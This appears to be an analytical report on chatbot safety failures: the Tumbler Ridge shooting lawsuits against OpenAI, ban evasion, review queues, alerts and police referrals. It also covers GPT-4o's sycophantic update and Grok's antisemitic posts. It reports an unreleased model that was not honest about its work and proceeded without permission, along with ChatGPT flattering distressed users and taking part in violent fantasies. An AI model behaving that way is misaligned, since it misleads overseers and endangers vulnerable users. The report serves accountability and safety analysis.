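A ban does much less to stop a person who wants to shoot people than to stop a spammer, who needs an account to send spam through the service. It takes away ChatGPT's help, which is a sound reason to impose it, but the user still has the intention and can carry on elsewhere, out of the company's sight.

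The plaintiffs claim that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent content. OpenAI replies that, after a series of cautious answers, she complained about the new version and said she would switch to other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). If that is right, the stricter replies worked as OpenAI intended, but they may also have sent her to another company's chatbot, whose operator would not have known about the ban.

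These exchanges took place months after OpenAI closed her first account, so she was almost certainly using another. ChatGPT was giving careful replies to a banned user while OpenAI, the company says, did not know she had returned. Safety training had some effect on the conversation but did not alert anyone to it. OpenAI's critics allege the same in the Raine case.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the court ChatGPT had declined more than 1,800 of her requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Its figures show that ChatGPT often turned her down, but not how it behaved the rest of the time, and Harrison Dupré describes logs in which it took part in her fantasies of mass murder.

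The 1,800 refusals could also have served as a warning. If they were spread over the 14 months from December 2024, she received about four a day. It is unclear how many came from the second account. ChatGPT refuses many requests that have nothing to do with violence, so the total alone would be a crude signal. But a count limited to violent requests would require only a record of what ChatGPT had already refused, not a new classifier for danger.

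### How a banned user came back

OpenAI already had a system for recognising people who open a new account after a ban, including a ban for violence. O'Leary acknowledged that Van Rootselaar got past it, but did not describe how it works. Such systems generally compare new accounts with banned ones. Allowing looser matches catches more of the people who return, but also locks out people who merely share a home or a school computer with a banned user.

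OpenAI found the second account after her name became public, which suggests that the company already held enough information to connect her with it once staff knew whom to look for. A shared name would be a poor reason to ban someone automatically, but it could justify a review by a person, at least when the banned user had seemed violent. O'Leary promised to improve the system and to prioritise "the highest risk offenders". For that small group, OpenAI could accept looser matches and more false alarms than it would for spammers.

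The classifiers that flagged the first account should also have been checking the second, whoever owned it, so OpenAI could have caught her without recognising who she was. Perhaps her later messages scored below the threshold, or perhaps they produced a flag that nobody linked to the earlier ban. O'Leary also committed OpenAI to periodically assessing the thresholds its automated systems use for violence. That would help if her messages had scored too low, but not if a flag had gone unlinked.

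### Is OpenAI like a psychotherapist?

The law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argued in a filing of 29 October that OpenAI did have such a duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. He cited a California case that gave psychotherapists a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten.

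The best-known ruling of this kind is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The case is a useful precedent for the plaintiffs, but it also shows that reporting a threat to the police is not always enough.

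OpenAI and Altman asked the court on 18 November to dismiss all 41 suits. McIntyre quotes their lawyers as arguing that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT are "licensed psychotherapist[s]" under California law. In an unredacted version of the motion, released on 7 December, OpenAI also denied having the duty of a therapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person".

The second point may be the stronger. A court could base a company's duties on what its product does rather than on whether it has a licence. But if Van Rootselaar never told ChatGPT whom she meant to attack, even a licensed therapist might have had no duty to warn under this rule. The legal test would then have the same gap as a referral rule that requires a target.

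The comparison with therapy has other weaknesses. A therapist meets the patient, can ask questions and takes on a limited number of people, whereas OpenAI's reviewers saw text from someone they had never met, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. But the plaintiffs don't have to show that OpenAI should have understood every user, because its staff had singled out this one, read her messages and judged them serious enough for a ban.

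That also distinguishes the case from the one over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In that case, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The second argument is harder to make about an account that the company had considered reporting.

OpenAI's lawyers also argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. This argument seems more relevant to the claim that ChatGPT's replies aided and abetted the shooter than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, since a decision not to call is not obviously speech.

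The two sides also disagree about where to try the cases. The plaintiffs say that nearly everyone who handled the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could limit some families' compensation to little more than funeral costs.

### Should the law require a report?

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that they were disappointed. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly. Solomon told BetaKit (*OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*) that a law requiring companies to report would be compatible with his preference for light regulation, but that he wanted to give OpenAI a chance to act first. Canada's privacy law did not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police, and in late May Giansante found that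 AI companies still had no such duty.

British Columbia has taken a harder line, with Eby calling for one national minimum standard for reports because companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". The province filed its own lawsuit in September, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said then that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Eby also accused the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

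Giansante argues for a legal duty by comparing AI companies with other industries. Banks must report transactions they suspect of funding terrorism, and health professionals have duties to report patients who seem seriously dangerous. An AI company that sets its own threshold, and faces no penalty for setting it badly, will tend to do nothing.

Geist agrees that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban alone, but he opposes a general duty to report. Such a duty would make companies monitor what users write, whereas most AI regulation concerns the chatbot's output. If the threshold for reporting were low, users could face police investigations "or worse" over private messages. The same reasoning would apply to email and texts. Geist prefers disclosure because it would let the public judge whether companies follow their own standards.

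Publishing the standard would not have changed the decision in June 2025, but outsiders could have objected to the words "credible and imminent planning" before anyone died, and they could now check whether OpenAI had followed its own rule. Geist also accepts that governments could set uniform requirements if the published standards prove too strict, so he and Giansante differ mainly on whether to legislate before or after seeing how the companies decide.

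The comparison with banks also suggests a compromise. Canadian banks send their reports to a financial intelligence agency, which decides what to pass on to the police. Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed something similar, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. Doubtful cases could be reported to such a body at a lower threshold than to the police, because a report wouldn't by itself send an officer to anyone's home. Strangers would still read more private conversations, which is part of Geist's objection.

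### The privacy investigation in British Columbia

British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner is also investigating OpenAI. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) says the investigation covers how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, and whether that use was appropriate given "the potential for responses to influence behaviour". This matches the plaintiffs' complaint about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar more closely than it matches OpenAI's failure to call the police.

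The commissioner's office asked OpenAI in February for its policies, its practices and details of the shooter's interactions with its products. OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the material. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order. The office announced the challenge on 27 October, and its *Newsroom* listed no further release about it during November.

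In the California cases, OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law as one reason to keep the chat logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the argument as vague on 3 December and noted that the province opposed sealing. Her ruling gives the commissioner many of the conversations without OpenAI's cooperation, but the office would still need the company's internal policies to compare what ChatGPT did with what OpenAI had intended.

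## How many flagged conversations human reviewers can read

In June 2025 OpenAI's reviewers read Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages and considered whether to call the police. They can give only a limited number of users that much attention. The Pulitzer Center investigation *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, published by early November 2026, describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

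OpenAI also describes its review teams as small. In August 2025 it wrote that "a small team trained on our usage policies" reviews the conversations of users who plan to harm others. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) used almost the same words for the people who check alerts about self-harm. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, so any long delay probably comes while a case waits for a person.

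OpenAI has many more people reading chats to improve its models than reviewing them for safety. Leaked documents show that these readers see users' prompts, and that some of the chats contain sensitive personal information, according to Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, puts the number of contractors in the hundreds. The two jobs aren't interchangeable, because a contractor who rates answers can work from a sample at any hour, while a safety reviewer has to find a particular person in time. Still, the difference in numbers suggests that the size of the safety team is partly a spending decision.

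### How many flags to expect

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, when OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI wants to moderate your content* reports "millions" each week, but that count also includes people who seem emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The table below calculates how a classifier would perform with these numbers, and with a much rarer danger that affects one user in a million. The error rates are illustrative and don't describe OpenAI's real classifiers. The false positive rate is the share of harmless users the classifier flags.

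| | Signs of suicidal planning | One-in-a-million danger |
|---|---|---|
| Users affected in a week | 1,200,000 | 800 |
| Recall (assumed) | 95% | 90% |
| False positive rate (assumed) | 1% | 0.1% |
| True flags | 1,140,000 | 720 |
| False flags | about 8 million | about 800,000 |
| Precision | 12% | 0.09% |
| Full-time reviewers, at five minutes a flag | about 19,000 | about 1,670 |

Seven out of eight flags in the first column are false, even though these would be good classifiers by most standards. For every user who shows signs of suicidal planning, there are more than 600 who don't, so a small error rate among those users produces more false flags than true ones, even when the classifier catches most of the real cases.

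In the second column, only about one flag in 1,100 is real. A reviewer who reads 12 cases an hour for 40 hours a week would find a real one roughly every two weeks. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are that rare, a familiar problem in airport baggage screening. The software would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless user in a million for even half of these flags to be right.

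The 1% false positive rate in the first column may well be too pessimistic. OpenAI could hardly have arrived at an estimate of 0.15% with a tool that wrongly flags 1% of users, unless it corrected for the errors afterwards. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision would rise to 59%, but a small team still couldn't read every flagged conversation because there are too many true cases. Even if a perfect classifier flagged only the 1.2 million people, reading each case for five minutes would take 2,500 full-time reviewers. So however precise its classifier is, a company has to decide which real cases of suicide risk a person should see.

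The table also counts each user once. Adam Raine's parents allege that his messages produced more than 20 flags a week by April 2025. If every flag opened a separate case, the queue would be many times longer, and 20 reviewers might each see one worrying message without knowing about the other 19. Grouping flags by user fixes both problems and takes little extra work.

### Ways to shorten the queue

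A company can divide human review into stages. OpenAI's reviewers already do something like this, since they can dismiss a case or send it on for closer review. Suppose that in the one-in-a-million example, a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flag and passes on 5% of them for a 20-minute reading.

Another option is an automated second reading, in which a larger and slower model reads the flagged conversation with its context and discards the cases it considers harmless. Suppose this model keeps 2% of the false flags. The table assumes that either method passes on 90% of the true flags:

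| Method | Full-time reviewers | Dangerous users who get a proper reading |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads every flag for five minutes | 1,670 | 720 of 800 |
| 30-second look, then 20 minutes for 5% | 500 | 648 of 800 |
| Automated second reading, then five minutes each | 35 | 648 of 800 |

The automated reading saves by far the most work, but the saving depends on the second model letting through only 2% of the harmless conversations it reads. The first model has already flagged these conversations by mistake, as it might a thriller writer's notes on a shooting, and the second may make the same mistake. If it let through 20% of them, the company would need about 335 reviewers.

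The two methods would also miss different people. A reviewer with half a minute can recognise a song lyric or a school essay, but can't notice that somebody's messages have become steadily darker over two months. The model can read all two months of messages, but it may miss the same kinds of cases as the first classifier, and nobody at the company will see any of the 72 dangerous users it discards unless staff also read a sample of the rejected cases.

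OpenAI has published some evidence on how well software reads conversations. Its alignment researchers use AI judges to look for faults in the model's behaviour across millions of conversations. OpenAI reports that the judges quote their evidence and sometimes find problems that users don't seem to notice. But because the judges look for misbehaviour by the chatbot, they may not flag a conversation in which the chatbot behaves well and the user is in danger.

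OpenAI's automated "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT the safety-related context of a conversation, come closer to what a reviewer would need. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The summaries are nearly always relevant, but their details are less reliable. An average factuality score of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contain a trivial slip, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth is badly wrong. A reviewer who read such a summary to save time would want to know which, because one wrong detail, such as who owns the gun, can change the decision.

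A priority queue puts the most alarming cases first without reducing the number of cases to read. Suppose 20,000 flags arrive each week and the team can read 16,000. If the team reads them in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 4,000 a week, and after ten weeks a new case waits two and a half weeks, however urgent it is. With a priority queue, the team reads urgent cases almost at once and never reaches the lowest-ranked fifth. That is clearly better as long as the ranking is good. A case like Raine's last photograph, which his parents' lawyers say scored 0% for self-harm, would go to the bottom if the queue ranked each item by its own score alone.

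Fast review also requires enough staff. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for illness and holidays. That desk can handle 12 five-minute cases an hour. If 30 arrive in the same hour, some could wait more than two hours, even if the desk has enough capacity on average.

### Alerts to a parent or a trusted contact

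Review is only useful if the reviewer can do something with the result. For an adult at risk of suicide, OpenAI's newest option is Trusted Contact, which it began to introduce on 7 May 2026. As OpenAI describes it, the feature works like this:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline, the user can ask somebody else.
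3. When automated monitoring detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. Trained reviewers look at the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short email, text message or in-app notification. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to talk about it. It contains no chat details.

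Either of them can end the arrangement at any time. Unlike a hotline banner, it reaches someone who knows the user even if the user does nothing. Telling the user first is fair and may prompt some people to make the call themselves, but others may say less from then on.

The main limitation is that the user has to set it up beforehand, so it doesn't protect people who have nobody to name or who don't expect to need help. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, would have had little reason to enrol, and an alert about self-harm might not have covered his delusions.

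The one-hour target is ambitious, and OpenAI says in its announcement that it strives to meet it. If 8 million people enrolled, or 1% of weekly users, the error rates in the suicide example would produce about 91,000 flags a week, enough work for 190 reviewers. A small team could meet the target only if far fewer people enrol, the software is much more precise, or the threshold for a "serious safety concern" is much higher than signs of suicidal planning.

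Enrolment could also make the flags more reliable, because people who name a contact may be more likely than average to need one. If 3% of them showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, instead of 0.15%, the same classifier's precision would rise from 12% to about 75%.

Parents with linked accounts have been able to get alerts about a teenager's acute distress since September 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has also alerted linked parents when it deactivates their child's account over violence, and that it is working on a similar alert for accounts it pauses. The deactivation alert partly fixes a weakness of bans, since otherwise nobody outside the company learns from the ban that a teenager has been writing about killing people. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar before it had any parental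 controls.

These alerts have not worked reliably. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for users under 18. The group called it an unacceptable risk and found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that some of the promised guardrails did not work as OpenAI had described. A few days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of the most relevant failure here, that the safeguards did not alert parents.

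When a parent gets no alert, an outsider can't easily tell whether the classifier missed the messages, the case was still in the queue, or a reviewer read it and decided it wasn't serious.

OpenAI also estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour and moves those who seem to be under 18 into the teen version. Adults it moves by mistake can prove their age through a verification company. Age estimation extends the stricter content rules to teenagers who never gave their age, but OpenAI still has no parent to alert if a teenager hasn't linked their account to a parent's, perhaps because they get on badly.

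### More than 200 referrals

Referring users to the police is the last resort, for those who seem to pose a credible and imminent risk to others. In its post of 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed more than 200 referrals for July to September, or about 15 a week. A small team could write that many reports, but finding the right users to report is harder.

OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of users, flags or reviewed cases that the referrals came from, and Rijo notes that it also doesn't break them down by country, agency or type of threat. Without those totals, readers can't rule out that OpenAI is reporting far too few people, or mostly the wrong ones. If one user in a million was dangerous throughout the quarter, there were about 800 such people, and 200 referrals covered at most a quarter of them. If the rate was one in ten million, there were only 80, and at least 120 of the referrals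 were about somebody who posed no such danger.

OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence. One, from the Florida television station WPBF, is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. Stalking normally has a particular victim, so the police know whom to protect. That makes this case a more favourable example than a vague threat against a school.

The other story is about the Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days. Rijo gives his release date as 13 August, so if the detention was continuous, it began around 20 June. OpenAI's report about him would then have come before the third quarter began, and his case would not be among the 200.

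OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It will explain how the company detects and investigates violence, and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". But as Rijo points out, OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figures, such as the number of bans, referrals by country or chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

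The October post also announced measures that need no reviewer. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's reason for asking, and won't reconstruct how an attacker got their weapons. Users can still ask how an attack affected a community and how to spot warning signs. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even when nothing suggests that they mean harm. These rules don't require identifying the one dangerous user among a million curious ones, so the base rate no longer matters. But they also withhold information from the curious users, such as a 17-year-old writing a history essay.

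### What a false alarm can do

The Brazilian case is also the closest thing to public evidence that one of OpenAI's referrals caused harm, although it may not have been a false alarm. The man is accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. When he was released, he had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but if the man didn't mean what he wrote, he lost nearly eight weeks of freedom and contact with his son over a false alarm.

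His lawyer's complaint that investigators received only the man's own messages is serious whether or not the accusation against him is true. A threat reads differently if ChatGPT had just agreed to write a crime story, or had been encouraging him. The case also passed through two governments, and officials at each step relied on what the previous ones had sent. OpenAI says its reviewers look at the surrounding conversation, and the police need it just as much.

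In 2021 Google's photo storage service flagged medical photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son for a doctor. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, the *New York Times* reported in 2022. Google's process included human review, so having a person check flagged material does not guarantee that they will recognise an innocent explanation.

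Mistakenly alerting a trusted contact does much less damage than mistakenly alerting the police. It may lead to an awkward phone call, which is a reason for a lower alert threshold. Parental alerts fall somewhere in between, because teenagers don't choose who receives them the way they would choose a trusted contact, and they may have written about something they had good reason to keep private.

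A count of wrong alerts would miss some of the harm. People who fear a police visit may stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts, even if they would have taken its advice to call a helpline. To protect privacy, OpenAI leaves transcripts out of its notices to trusted contacts, so a mistaken notice doesn't reveal the user's conversations to a friend or relative.

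## Two updates that weakened safeguards: ChatGPT in April 2025 and Grok in July 2025

Safeguards can also stop working when a company updates its chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In July xAI updated the software behind @Grok, the account that answers users in public threads on X, and the account posted antisemitic messages for much of the next day. That update changed only the instructions that reached Grok, not the model itself.

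### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong or bad for them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction to avoid it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the April version went beyond flattery: it validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". A moderation classifier could easily miss such a reply, because nothing in it is violent, sexual or hateful.

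To train an update, OpenAI has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

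A thumbs-up can reward flattery because people usually give it right after reading the answer. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and open a bookshop may enjoy an enthusiastic reply today and regret following it a year later, but the button records only the first reaction. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter review from earlier the same week, concedes that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Careful raters can also reward flattery. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a well-written reply that affirmed a misconception over a more accurate one.

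An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the question about the bookshop has two possible replies, and training favours the one with the higher combined reward. The main signal gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Three changes each move 12 percentage points of weight from the main signal to user feedback:

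| Changes made | Weight on user feedback | Reward for honesty | Reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One | 12% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Two | 24% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| All three | 36% | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Engineers who tested the changes one at a time, or even in pairs, would see honesty win every time.

### Why the tests did not stop the launch

OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results of its automated tests in areas such as maths, coding and personality were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy mainly harms users who mean no harm. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's. These users liked the new version and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users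 lost touch with reality*, were more likely to come back every day.

The A/B test partly repeated the mistake made in training, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward signal had trained the model to improve. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the answers were better.

The best warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model at length before launch in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". This time, some of them felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could confirm or dispel this impression, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company gave more weight to users' approval than to the staff's impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

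Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote in its review that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. If the employees are right, OpenAI released the update even though its staff had detected the problem.

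Georgetown Law also points to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and to a press report, two weeks before the launch, that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts may have contributed to the lack of a sycophancy test. They explain the final decision to launch less well, since the testers OpenAI still had did notice something wrong.

### Withdrawing the update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. When one asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took around 24 hours. Some people had therefore used the new version for four or five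 days.

The rollback didn't fully remove the sycophancy. OpenAI went back only to its late-March version, which Sam Altman had also called too sycophantic, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT began in May, after the rollback.

OpenAI also had few ways to find out whom the flattery had harmed. Its investigators were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress, so the company relied heavily on complaints. Complaints are a poor guide to this kind of harm because users who believe the praise have no reason to complain.

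### Sixteen hours of Grok

Elon Musk said on 4 July 2025 that xAI had significantly improved Grok. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over that holiday weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated separate software that prepared the input for @Grok.

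The next day @Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and described sexual violence against an X user. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). xAI's staff noticed bad replies that morning but did not switch off the account until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. The update had been live for 16 hours.

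xAI explained that the update had accidentally revived some deprecated instructions, meaning old lines that it no longer intended to use, and added them to what Grok received. To find the harmful ones, its engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what difference it makes. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the three lines they blamed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

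The last two instructions were risky on X, though they would look harmless in most chatbots. The post that Grok answers may be hate speech, and a bot that matches its tone will produce more of it. Grok's replies also appear in the thread, so each hateful reply could have made the next one more likely.

In an August letter obtained by Jewish Insider, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that xAI had not altered the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), training data or fine-tuning. Her account explains why the posts began when they did, but it is less convincing about their content, because none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Members of the House had asked in July why people shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected biases in the model itself. A model with stronger safety training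 might have refused to join in, even with the same instructions.

xAI was also changing Grok's politics on purpose that week. The Decoder describes tests by the *New York Times* in which xAI's updates had, by 11 July, moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. This doesn't prove that the deliberate changes caused the antisemitic posts, and xAI's experiments pointed to other lines. But xAI published its conclusions without the detailed results, so outsiders can't check how much the weekend's new line contributed.

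Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. That is close to ChatGPT's sycophancy, although Grok was echoing hateful posts rather than giving users the praise they wanted.

### Changing the model or its instructions

A chatbot's reply depends on the model's parameters and on the text the model receives, including the system prompt. Retraining changes the parameters, and nobody can read them to find which one made the model flatter people. The system prompt is written in ordinary sentences that a company can add or delete in minutes. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that changing it can quickly alter a model's behaviour without a full update.

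| | ChatGPT, April 2025 | @Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **What changed** | The model, through new training | Instructions that other software added |
| **Who was exposed** | People using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | People on X, including those only reading a thread |
| **Time before the company acted** | About three days | 16 hours |
| **First response** | A new system prompt | Switching the account off |
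| **Full correction** | Restoring an earlier model | Deleting the old instructions |

The distinction between changing a model and changing its prompt is less clear in practice. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said that the April update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI first changed the prompt, which was faster than replacing the model but left the flattering model in place.

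Changes to instructions are easy to reverse, but also easy to release without much testing. xAI says it tests each new model first by itself and then as part of @Grok, with the system prompt and a simulated range of X users. Those tests can show that one combination of model and instructions is safe, but the 7 July update gave the same model extra instructions, so the earlier results no longer applied. xAI hasn't said whether it tested that update before release. Even if it did, a test using the intended prompt would not have included the lines that the live system added by mistake.

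Publishing the prompt has a similar limitation. Outsiders could read and criticise the "politically incorrect" line, but a published file may omit text that other software adds before the prompt reaches the model.

### How a score can rise while safety falls

A company weighs many test results before a release, and averaging them can hide a serious decline in one. Suppose a company runs ten tests with equal weight. A new version gains one point on nine of them and loses eight on the tenth, which measures whether the model corrects users' mistakes. The average still rises by 0.1 points. If the company had never written the tenth test, the average would rise by a full point, and the results would not show the decline at all.

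User trials can also hide harm because the people most at risk are a very small group. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. In a trial with 10,000 people, that would be about seven. If an update made all seven worse but pleased an extra 100 of the others, the update would look like an improvement in the trial. Some of the seven might press thumbs-up, since a person with a delusion may be glad when the chatbot agrees.

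Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. With 500 to 1,500 such people in the trial, OpenAI could have detected an effect on them, but only if it had looked for one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits would still have wrongly favored the update.

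### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

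GPT-5 provided the first major evidence that the new tests helped. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports OpenAI figures showing that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% in targeted tests. In early real use, the rate fell 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. These are the company's own measurements, but outside researchers from Common Sense Media and Stanford also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns over a long conversation.

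The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, which gave the team a reason to make the chatbot more agreeable again. It is hard to tell from the outside whether they did. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* covers users who say the flattery is as bad as ever, but the reporter's five informal tests suggested otherwise.

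OpenAI's promise to block launches faced a clearer test in September 2026, when the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). The model had become less "lazy" about finishing tasks, but according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, it wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes continued without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when it gets difficult.

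In April 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but in 2026 a decline in honesty helped stop a launch. This is good evidence that OpenAI has changed its rules. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch a harm it had not anticipated, because deception had been on its list of concerns for more than a year.

### What xAI changed

xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the software around @Grok and said it had added new monitoring and checks before release. It also simulated the posts and threads that had set off the antisemitic replies, to confirm that the fix worked. Engineers call this a regression test when they repeat it after later updates. It is a reliable way to stop the same fault from coming back, but it can't detect a different one.

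Within a week, two different faults appeared in Grok 4, a new model that xAI had released the day after the posts. Willison quotes xAI's explanation of them. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found a meme about the July posts and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Deleting the old instructions could not have prevented the surname answer, because it came from web pages. xAI changed the prompt again to address both faults.

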